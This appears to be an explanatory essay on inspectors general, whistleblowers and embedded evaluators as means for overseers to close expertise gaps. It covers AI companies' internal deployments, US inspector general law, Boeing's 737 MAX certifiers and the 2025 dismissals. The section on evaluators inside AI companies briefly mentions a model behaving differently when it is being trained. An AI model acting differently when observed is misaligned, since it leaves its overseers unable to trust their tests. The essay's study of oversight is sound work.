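# Inspectors General and Whistleblowers as Substitutes for Overseer Expertise

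## What overseers cannot see for themselves, and what insiders know

Legislatures, regulators and courts (here called overseers) rarely know the work they oversee as well as the people who do it, so they rely on inspectors general and whistleblowers to learn what goes on inside an organisation. An inspector general is an official who, by statute, works inside a government agency with a staff of auditors and investigators and must report to the legislature as well as to the agency's head. A whistleblower is someone with inside knowledge, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing to a person or body able to act on it. The expertise gap is the difference between what the people doing the work know and what an overseer can find out or understand unaided. An insider channel is any arrangement that brings insiders' knowledge to overseers.

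AI regulators face a wide gap of this kind. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors may notice a fault and complain. When it runs a model only for its own staff, none of them sees it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared American and European rules as of January 2026 and concluded that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them. These systems can be riskier than the ones sold, because companies often keep versions that comply with any request and may let them read the firm's own code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

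A regulator can't simply demand the information either. A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would first have to know whom to ask, and they can't see a system that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper observe that such a system could run for years in breach of the bill until a whistleblower came forward or the company released it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, go further and require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But the regulator gets the summary without the test results behind it, and neither law provides an independent way to check it.

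Little had changed by the autumn of 2026. US developers still had no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) called for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as on public releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). European law already reaches further. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. The European Commission gained the power to fine such developers in August 2026. By October it was reading replies from more than 30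 companies to its questions about safety measures (Arab48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*), though it was still relying on the companies' own accounts.

### Facts, skill and standards

The word "expertise" covers three things that an overseer may lack. The first is knowledge of what happened, such as that a company let a model with its refusals removed start training runs. The second is the skill to interpret that fact. An official might have the complete log of those runs and be unable to tell a routine experiment from a system that has escaped its limits. The third is a standard for judging whether the conduct is acceptable, which even an official who can interpret the log may not have.

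Missing standards are easy to overlook, and the AI statutes contain examples. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the term. The European code of practice tells developers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, but largely lets them judge what is material. In a borderline case, a regulator with perfect information about a company's systems would still not know whether the company had broken the rule.

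Insiders are most useful as a source of facts. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation whose wrongdoing they reported, and at least 90% had "complete" knowledge of it, meaning that they knew its general scope and nature but not necessarily every detail. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was a continuing practice rather than a single event, so even a late report could describe something still going on. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is biased, because it consists of famous cases in which somebody reported successfully. It cannot show how many colleagues worked close to the same facts and failed to recognise them.

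Skill is harder to hand over. An engineer can explain what a log means, but an official who cannot read the log cannot check the explanation either. The official now depends on the engineer instead of the company. That may well be an improvement, since the engineer may have less to hide, but the official does not understand much more than before. Overseers can also hire people with the skill directly. The Commission, for example, draws on the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts, Arab48 reports.

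Insiders cannot set standards with any authority. Employees can describe what their profession regards as reckless, and an overseer would be foolish to ignore them, but legislatures and courts must decide whether the law should forbid the conduct.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists studied much of this problem in the US Congress. Max Weber had argued that officials protect their position by keeping their knowledge secret, so a legislature that delegates work to them in effect loses control of it. Congress seemed to fit this account because it appeared to put little effort into watching its agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) disputed that reading by distinguishing two forms of oversight.

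*Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* describes "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for misconduct itself by sampling an agency's procedures. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress relies on interest groups and constituents to report misconduct, and it can write an agency's procedures to give the groups it favours easy access. Bawn (1994) explains in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the prospect of a complaint alone deters some misbehaviour, so a lack of patrols doesn't prove that Congress lacks control.

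*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) lists three ways a legislator can get information: direct monitoring, the agency's own report and the report of a knowledgeable third party. Direct monitoring takes time, which offsets some of the benefit of leaving the work to specialists. The agency has the knowledge but may prefer not to share it. A third party saves the legislator effort but can mislead the legislator for its own ends.

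An expertise gap shifts this choice towards alarms. In the basic version of Lupia and McCubbins's model, a legislator who pays for a patrol learns the truth. They add in a footnote that the patrol could succeed only some of the time, which is surely more realistic for technical work, where inspectors may see everything but understand only part of it. If a patrol costs 10 units and uncovers the truth one time in three, each discovery costs 30 units on average. A wider gap raises the cost of each discovery by patrol but not the cost of waiting for someone to raise an alarm.

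Overseers can still patrol difficult work. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at plants and give them real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed protocols before they begin trials. Kwon and Casper contrast both with AI. In each case the government paid for staff who could understand what they were looking at.

The classic fire alarm is also missing in the AI case. In McCubbins and Schwartz's account, the alarm was to be raised by people outside the agency who felt the effects of its decisions. An AI system that only employees use has no customers to complain about it. That leaves the employees, who fit awkwardly into the list of three sources because they know what the organisation knows but don't necessarily share its wish to keep quiet. Kwon and Casper call whistleblower protection essential because there may be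 nobody else who can report violations reliably. An inspector general combines the patrol and the fire alarm by monitoring the agency from a permanent post inside it and also taking complaints.

Reliance on alarms has a serious weakness, however, because those who sound them usually have a stake in the matter. Bawn notes that their reports are not necessarily credible. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe two ways in which a "sentinel", their word for the watcher, can fail. First, it may not report errors in its own favour. Students complain to the professor about a grade that is too low but never about one that is too high, and an agency's clients behave in much the same way. Second, a sentinel with extreme views may sound so many alarms over small matters that the overseer stops listening. In elections, Cameron and Gordon find that alarms from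 challengers can inform voters well, provided that voters can verify them with almost no effort. An overseer who knows much less than the agency would find such verification difficult.

Lupia and McCubbins offer a partial solution. In their model, an informant tells the legislator that a proposed policy is better or worse than the existing one, and the informant may be lying. Let *t* be the penalty for a lie and *v* the probability that a third party reveals the truth. The expected penalty for lying is then *t* × *v*. If *t* is 10 and *v* is 0.2, the expected penalty is 2, and the legislator can rule out every lie that would gain the informant less than 2. The legislator still does not know whether the message is true, but has fewer possible lies to consider.

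Besides the penalty, three conditions help the legislator learn from an alarm: a real chance of verification, interests close to the legislator's, and a visible action that took effort or personal risk. A whistleblower who risks a career clearly meets the last condition, but laws that make reporting safer reduce that risk and so make a report weaker evidence of sincerity. If the penalty and all three other conditions are absent, the legislator learns nothing from the alarm.

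### Officials who could be copied

Everything so far assumes that the insiders are human beings, each with one life and one career. That would not be true of brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer programs that reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any claim about how emulated officials would behave is conjecture.

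Suppose a tax agency scans one of its auditors and starts forty emulations from the scan. The auditor is the template and the forty emulations are copies. They start with the same memories and character, then drift apart as they handle different files and talk to different people. A saved emulation can also serve as a template, so the agency could later make more copies from one of the forty. All the emulations that descend from one template form a lineage. The agency might also store a record of one copy on Wednesday evening. This record is a saved state, and an emulation that the agency restarts from it on Friday will remember nothing of Thursday.

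An overseer of such an agency would need informants as much as any other overseer, but might have more trouble finding them if copies of one person share that person's blind spots and loyalties.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for relying on insiders, human or emulated, rests on five premises, all of which must hold for a wrong to be corrected through this channel. The table gives the probability of each premise, assuming the ones above it hold. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

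| Premise | Invented chance | Share of all wrongs still on course |
|---|---|---|
| An insider recognises the wrong | 0.8 | 80% |
| The insider is willing to report it | 0.5 | 40% |
| The insider can report it and survive | 0.7 | 28% |
| A recipient who is not an expert believes the report | 0.6 | about 17% |
| Someone with the power to act does so | 0.6 | about 10% |

The chances multiply because each step applies only to the wrongs that made it through the one before. None of the five figures looks very low by itself, but together they leave nine in ten wrongs uncorrected. For the channel to correct half of all wrongs, each premise would need about a 0.87 chance of holding.

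In the third premise, "survive" has to mean that the insider remains able to answer questions and produce documents until the recipient has finished. It can't mean escaping harm, because an employer can ruin an informant whose report still succeeds. In Beri and Baker's sample, which included only successful reports, between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harm that doesn't stop the insider from helping still matters, because colleagues who see it become less willing to report later wrongdoing.

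Having more insiders raises the chance that a wrong is corrected. With the invented numbers, the first three premises hold for a single insider 28% of the time. If three insiders notice and decide independently, the premises hold for at least one of them about 63% of the time, and the share of wrongs corrected rises from 10% to about 23%. That share can't exceed 36%, however many insiders there are, unless several reports persuade the recipient better than one does. The gain disappears if the insiders all miss the same things or keep silent together.

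Two conclusions might follow from the five premises. The strong one is that insider channels are a substitute for expertise, so that an overseer who knows nothing of the work could control it through insiders about as well as an expert overseer would. The weak one is that they are a complement, adding to whatever the overseer can find out for itself. A correction rate of 10% would refute the strong claim unless expert overseers did equally badly, but it would be consistent with the weak claim. If patrols corrected 30% of wrongs and the channel then corrected a tenth of the remainder, together they would correct 37%, not counting any wrongs that officials never commit for fear of a report.

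The last two premises concern the recipient, not the insider. Hiring a few people who can read the log would probably raise both chances. If each rose to 0.9, the overall rate would more than double, to about 23%. But the overseer would then be relying on its own expertise, which it shouldn't need if the strong claim is true.

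## How a statutory inspector general works

In the United States, inspectors general supply some of the expertise that members of Congress lack. Before Congress created them, an agency's auditors, if it had any, might work for the manager whose programmes they examined. After congressional investigators found mismanagement and weak auditing at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, Congress created an inspector general there by statute in 1976. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created twelve more. As of July 2026 there were 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The Act governs 63 of them, and separate laws govern the other seven, including the CIA's.

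Congress has substantially amended the Act four times. In 1988 it extended the system to smaller bodies and gave the offices in larger agencies their own budget accounts. In 2008 it set up a council to coordinate the offices and gave inspectors general access to independent legal counsel. In 2016 it strengthened their access to records, and in 2022 it put new limits on removing them and on who may fill a vacancy.

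### Appointment and reporting

The president appoints 35 of the 70 statutory inspectors general with the Senate's consent, mostly at cabinet departments and large agencies. The heads of the bodies under scrutiny appoint the other 35. The U.S. Code requires both to ignore party and look for ability in "accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration, or investigations". The list does not include scientific or technical fields such as medicine, engineering and computing, so an inspector general at a nuclear regulator does not need to know any physics.

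An inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency's head, but the head may not stop an audit, investigation or subpoena, except at a few agencies on grounds such as national security. The president can remove presidentially appointed inspectors general, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons. In 2025 the president removed 18 without giving that notice.

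The office writes a semiannual report for the agency's head and Congress on the problems it has found, the recommendations it has made and the earlier recommendations the agency has not carried out. The office must also describe any retaliation against whistleblowers and any attempt by the agency to interfere with its work. The head has 30 days to send the report to Congress and may add comments but not change the text.

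An inspector general who learns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" abuse must tell the agency's head immediately instead of waiting for the next six-month report. The head must send the inspector general's report to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days, which leaves at most a week to settle the matter privately. Officials call this report a seven-day letter.

### What the office can demand and what it can't

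An inspector general has the right to see all the agency's records on the programmes he or she oversees. Under the U.S. Code, this right overrides any other law unless Congress has expressly named the inspector general in a restriction. Evidence given to a grand jury is one exception and requires the attorney general's approval. AI regulators lack this power when a company keeps a model for its own staff.

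The office can also subpoena documents from contractors, banks and other outsiders, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. It cannot subpoena federal agencies, which are supposed to hand over their records without a subpoena. If an agency refuses, the inspector general's first recourse is to report the refusal to the agency's head, which helps if a subordinate is obstructing but is of little use if the head ordered the refusal.

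The Act lets inspectors general take sworn statements but does not let them subpoena testimony, so a contractor or former employee can often decline to talk. *House Report 115-799* supported a bill to let inspectors general compel testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees. The bill would have required three other inspectors general to review each request first. Some offices can compel testimony under separate laws.

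An inspector general can recommend a change but can't order one, which is the largest limit on the office. The agency's managers decide whether they agree, in a step legally termed a "management decision". They must decide within six months of an audit report and finish any action they chose within twelve. If they miss the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every semiannual report until they finish.

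There is a good reason for this weakness. An inspector general who ran part of a programme would later have to audit his or her own decisions. The House investigators whose work led to the 1976 law wanted an official with no responsibility for operating programmes, and the Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about recent efforts to involve inspectors general in designing defences against fraud. The serious drawback, in terms of the five premises, is that the office can do a great deal to establish that a report is true but must rely on others to act on it.

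### From a complaint to a recommendation

Suppose an employee who answers phones at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, notices that colleagues are skipping identity checks on people who call about a business. The employee reports this to the hotline of the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. This employee is hypothetical, but the inspector general published a review of the problem in August 2025.

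The office must protect the employee's identity and can't reveal it to Congress or the public without the employee's consent. Staff then decide what kind of review the complaint calls for. An investigation concerns particular people and can lead to prosecution or dismissal. An inspection usually covers one facility or one aspect of a programme. A performance audit may cover a whole programme and must meet stricter standards for evidence and documentation. The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs used all three to examine patient waiting times: an audit of several medical facilities in one region, an inspection of a single facility, and an investigation of employees who had allegedly manipulated the figures. At the IRS, one careless employee might justify an investigation, but a careless habit shared by many employees calls for a broader review.

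The reviewers would then collect the IRS's written procedure for checking callers and the records of calls and the refunds that followed, and interview the staff. They would mainly compare what employees did with what the procedure required. In the real case, employees had not followed the procedure, which allowed people to file fraudulent payroll tax forms and obtain refund cheques, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* by CIGIE, the coordinating council that Congress created in 2008. The inspector general identified about $55.6 million in possibly fraudulent cheques from January 2023 to July 2024. If reviewers have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a federal crime, the inspector general must also tell the attorney general.

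The inspector general finished by recommending that the IRS make its staff more aware of the scheme and require the full identity check. The IRS agreed, trained its employees and sent out alerts. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general must send each recommendation to the agency's head and to the relevant committees of Congress, and must post it online within three days of giving the head the final version.

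None of this required anyone in Congress to understand payroll tax. The inspector general turned an employee's observation into a finding backed by evidence, which a legislator could understand quickly. But the IRS had already written down how its staff should check a caller, so the reviewers had a standard to compare the facts against. An auditor applying the undefined word "extensively" in the AI statutes would have no comparable standard.

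Some observers argue that inspectors general spend too much effort on whether an agency followed the rules and too little on whether its programme worked. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, compared this to counting the people who turn up for job training without asking how many got and kept a job. Some inspectors general do examine results. In 2018 the one at the Department of Labor concluded that Job Corps, a training scheme, could not demonstrate that it had helped place its trainees in meaningful jobs related to their training. Still, compliance is easier to review than results for an auditor who knows less about the work than the people doing it.

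### Where the office gets its expertise

The law doesn't require an inspector general to know the agency's field, so the knowledge has to come from other people. The office hires its own staff without needing approval from the agency's managers. It can also bring in outside experts by the day, pay private firms for studies, and ask other government bodies for help. When news reports in 2023 described a culture of harassment at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, its inspector general put auditors, investigators and lawyers on one team. Another inspector general's office needed to search about 2,400 pension plans for signs of trouble, and got help from data analysts at a committee of inspectors general that Congress had set up to oversee pandemic spending. Together they built models to identify risky plans, and the work led to more than $260 million in recoveries.

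Staff who audit the same department for years also learn how it budgets, which databases matter and whom to ask. The agency's employees talk to them, through the hotline or in interviews, and one who knows why a number looks odd can save an auditor weeks. This is probably the hardest source of knowledge for an outsider to copy.

The same closeness can make an auditor too comfortable. CIGIE's quality standards list familiarity with the people under review as a threat to independence. So the closeness that narrows the expertise gap can also make auditors less willing to report what they find, and Congress has no reliable way to measure how far this has happened in any one office.

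### What the offices produce

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 13,800 people worked for inspectors general, on a budget of about $3.9 billion. That figure leaves out the intelligence agencies, whose budgets are classified. CIGIE reports that the offices issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports, closed 15,916 investigations and contributed to 3,957 successful criminal prosecutions. They also processed 825,027 hotline complaints, about 60 per employee and 52 per closed investigation. Many complaints must have been trivial, repeated or meant for another office, and some investigations start without a complaint. Even so, an insider with a serious report competes with many other callers.

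CIGIE measures recommendations by their dollar value. It estimates the potential savings for the year at $65.6 billion, or about $17 for every dollar spent on the offices.

| Category | Fiscal year 2025 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Funds that could be put to better use | $22.9 billion | Money that an agency could use more efficiently if it carried out a recommendation |
| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | Spending that auditors thought broke a rule, lacked adequate documents or was unnecessary |
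| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | Fines, restitution and settlements from court cases, plus voluntary repayments |

The first two categories record what auditors recommended, not what agencies saved. Suppose auditors question $100 million in grants because the receipts are missing. The agency finds receipts for $60 million, agrees that the government should not have paid the other $40 million, and recovers $10 million of it. The headline figure still includes the whole $100 million. In one real case, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found more than $548 million in unsupported costs in a relief programme for farm and food workers. "Unsupported" means only that the documents were inadequate when the auditors looked.

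The third category is firmer but still includes money that courts ordered and that defendants may never pay. Some savings may also be counted twice, because more than one office may report the same audit by the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which examines military contractors. The return of $17 compares the savings with the offices' own budgets and leaves out spending by other law enforcement agencies that worked on many of the investigations.

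Other features of the count lower the figure. Many recommendations have no dollar value. After the inquiry into harassment at the deposit insurer, all five senior officials examined in the second part of the report left the agency, but their departures add nothing to the total. Prevented fraud is also hard to count. In June 2025 the inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services took part in a series of health care prosecutions involving $14.6 billion in intended losses. CIGIE says that most of that money never reached the perpetrators, but the third category counts only money ordered or repaid, not payments prevented. No category covers misconduct that officials avoid because they expect an audit.

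The total also varies widely. Recommendations to put funds to better use came to $74.6 billion in fiscal year 2023 and $22.9 billion in 2025, a fall of more than two thirds. The offices probably did not become that much worse at their work in two years, so the figure is better read as a rough sign of how much money auditors have questioned than as a measure of how much wrongdoing they have corrected. It may also be out of date, since the Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis in which some offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026.

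### Other kinds of watchdog

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work from outside the agencies. It belongs to Congress, audits programmes across the whole government and writes the auditing standards that inspectors general must follow. It reported $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2025, according to HSToday's *GAO Releases 2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. That is almost the same as the inspectors general's total, but GAO claims a benefit only after an agency or Congress has acted on its work. Like an inspector general, GAO can't order anyone to act. Agencies and Congress have carried out about 77% of the recommendations on duplication and cost savings that it made from 2011 to 2026, FedScoop reports. GAO can compare 20 departments that have the same problem, which an inspector general confined to one of them normally can't. However, an inspector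 general is more likely to hear about a problem from employees who work close to it.

An ombudsman mainly helps people who have a complaint. Some ombudsmen have legal powers to investigate a public body, while those inside companies and universities usually work informally and in confidence to settle disputes without a formal finding. Helping complainants is not an inspector general's main role. Each of the larger inspector general offices outside the intelligence agencies must appoint a coordinator to tell employees how the law protects whistleblowers, but the coordinator may not act as an employee's lawyer or advocate.

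An internal compliance unit may have excellent auditors, a busy hotline and as much knowledge of the organisation as any inspector general, but it works for management, which can usually narrow an inquiry, keep the findings private or replace the person in charge. An agency's head can do some of these things to an inspector general too, particularly one he or she appointed, but has to do them with Congress's knowledge.

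### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. The stated aim was, in effect, to close the expertise gap between the evaluators and the company.

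NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing what was removed. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels get much less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

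METR may well be more skilled than a typical inspector general. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for instance because a model behaves differently when it is being trained. The Inspector General Act has no comparable requirement. Anthropic also wants the evaluators to hold no shares in the company.

METR has no legal right to be at Anthropic and is there because the company invited it. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides how much each may see. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. A bank, however, can't send its regulator away. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic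 became more open as the talks went on.

OpenAI's version shows how much a voluntary promise can change. The company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord that several AI companies had signed at the White House. An agency that gave its inspector general less access than the law requires would be breaking the law, whereas OpenAI, if Mowshowitz is right, has broken a promise and mainly faces criticism.

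### A hard case: Boeing's certifiers

Some insiders have a legal basis, a duty to the overseer and ample technical skill, but still don't qualify as inspectors general. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. At the time of the inquiries into the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff.

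Unlike inspectors general, these employees could find that a design met the rules, and the FAA would generally accept their finding. But they were taking part in the process that the FAA was supposed to oversee, Boeing paid their salaries, and they had no duty to report to Congress. They fit the definition of an insider channel, since their job was to represent the FAA inside the company, but they didn't have the independence that Congress tried to give inspectors general.

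Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, flight control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did checks on the FAA's behalf. The House transportation committee's 2020 final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cited a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees authorised to do such checks who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

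The committee also found that some of these employees had failed to tell the FAA things it needed to know. In some instances an authorised employee raised a concern with colleagues, including about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, but not with the FAA. So the first of the five premises held, because somebody inside the company had recognised the danger.

The inspector general at the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, examined the same events. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's unit was not set up to ensure its members were independent enough. The FAA didn't have enough staff to notice that the delegation was going wrong, and a lack of staff was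 also part of the reason it had delegated the work.

Congress responded in 2020 by prohibiting a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with employees doing the FAA's work. Boeing reorganised the unit. In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that the changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. An auditor who works for an inspector general has less reason to fear such retaliation, because the managers under review don't set the auditor's salary.

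## Dismissing, defunding and obstructing inspectors general

An inspector general's office is independent only if the officials it reviews can't dismiss the inspector general, cut its budget, stop it from hiring or withhold records from it. Losing any one of these protections can disable the office even while the Inspector General Act stays in force. The office may keep its hotline and website, so an employee who calls might not realise that hardly anyone is left to investigate.

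The Act protects inspectors general much more from their agency's head than from the president, who can remove them for almost any reason after notifying Congress. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has strained all four protections.

### Dismissals from 1981 to 2025

Ronald Reagan removed the sitting inspectors general when he took office in January 1981, little more than two years after Congress passed the Act. Members of both parties objected, and he reappointed some of them. The next mass removal at the start of a presidential term came in 2025.

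The removals in 2020 were fewer but more targeted. Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning Trump's dealings with Ukraine. He also dismissed Steve Linick at the State Department. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* reports that Trump also removed three acting inspectors general without a clear reason during his first term. Since 2008 the law had required 30 days' notice to Congress before a removal, and in 2022 Congress also required detailed reasons.

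On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump removed the inspectors general of most large departments. Published counts range from 17 to 19. *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) counts 18 agencies and notes that, among cabinet-level agencies, only the inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security kept their posts. The White House personnel office notified those dismissed in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers, networks and buildings.

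Just Security objects that an inspector general isn't supposed to share a president's priorities. That is mostly right, though inspectors general do choose what to audit, and a president elected to reduce health care fraud might reasonably want one who looks for it. But the email didn't identify any audit that an inspector general had neglected. The White House later called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", without giving a specific reason for each dismissal.

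Misconduct doesn't explain which inspectors general were dismissed. Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general at Homeland Security, kept his job even though a panel of his peers had recommended in 2024 that President Biden consider removing him for misconduct. Some later removals look more like reprisals. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) reports that several came soon after a critical report or after the inspector general passed a whistleblower's disclosure to Congress.

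### A violation without reinstatement

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025, arguing that Trump had given Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor a specific reason for any removal. They asked the court to declare the removals ineffective, let them return to work and award back pay. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate anyone, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*.

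Her decision depended on the rule that plaintiffs seeking reinstatement must normally show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair. Reyes treated the president's power to remove an inspector general as undisputed. The dispute was about how he had used it. If she reinstated the eight, Trump could send Congress a proper notice, put them on leave, and dismiss them again 30 days after the notice. The plaintiffs had therefore lost at most 30 days of work, which Reyes held was not irreparable.

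The reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, but it leaves the notice rule with very little force. The rule gives Congress time to question a removal before it happens, so Congress loses most when a president ignores the rule. The plaintiffs could seek a remedy only for their own loss, which was small. Members of the Senate filed a brief in the case, but neither chamber sued. A president who breaks the rule again would risk political criticism and perhaps a back-pay award.

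Reyes put the remaining claims on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment motions, which would let her decide the case without a trial. The Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing.

### What the Supreme Court decided

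The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed the president to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but overruled that precedent by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The majority held that the commission exercised executive power because it issued binding regulations, decided cases and sued on behalf of the United States.

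The Court did not rule on inspectors general, who mostly do none of those things. But many of them can obtain search warrants, carry firearms and make arrests, which are traditional executive functions. No court has decided whether their authority is significant enough to make them "officers" under the Constitution.

*Slaughter* changed little in practice for inspectors general appointed by the president, since the Act already let the president remove them. The ruling may matter more for those appointed by agency heads. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court left open whether a president can directly remove an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under a superior other than the president and whom a department head may appoint. If a president can, inspectors general appointed by agency heads could become as easy for a president to dismiss as those the president appoints.

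### Cutting money and staff

The administration's broadest attempt to cut off money targeted the council that coordinates the inspectors general. In late September 2025, the White House budget office said it would withhold the money Congress had approved for the council for the coming fiscal year, according to MS NOW's *The ugly motivation behind the White House’s war against inspectors general* (2025). The council's website went down, along with more than two dozen sites it ran for individual inspectors general. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* points out that those sites carried information for whistleblowers. An employee looking for where to report fraud could have found a dead link, even though the inspector general's office was still open.

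The budget office justified the cut by accusing inspectors general of corruption and partisanship. The council survived because members of the president's own party defended it. Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, demanded an explanation. Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026) recounts that after about six weeks, and objections from Senate Republicans, the White House released the money.

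A dispute at the Federal Housing Finance Agency shows how an agency's head can use the budget against a single office. The agency oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support much of the American mortgage market. Investigators at Fannie Mae had looked into whether senior officials improperly obtained prominent Democrats' mortgage records, and whether the agency's director, Bill Pulte, had the authority to seek them. Joe Allen, the agency's acting inspector general, passed their report to federal prosecutors. The administration then asked Allen to step down, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Talking Points Memo summarises.

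In 2026 Pulte moved to cut the inspector general's budget for the following year by more than 60%. Its staff told Congress that the office would have to shed 70% to 80% of its workforce and end essentially all criminal investigations. Talking Points Memo regards the cut as retaliation, and the timing makes that plausible. Pulte denies that he improperly obtained any files. Whatever his motive, he can use the budget to do great damage to an office that has investigated his conduct, even though the Act would forbid him to stop any particular audit.

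Inspector general offices across the government lost 16.6% of their workforce between January 2025 and early 2026, a larger share than the government as a whole lost, according to The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026). Inspectors general can hire without agency managers' approval, but that is little help when the administration itself restricts hiring.

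### Withholding records

In June 2025 René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Department of Education, told Congress that officials had unreasonably denied or repeatedly delayed her office's access to documents and staff. The office was examining the effects of job cuts at the department. Less than two weeks later Trump replaced her, citing his administration's "changed priorities".

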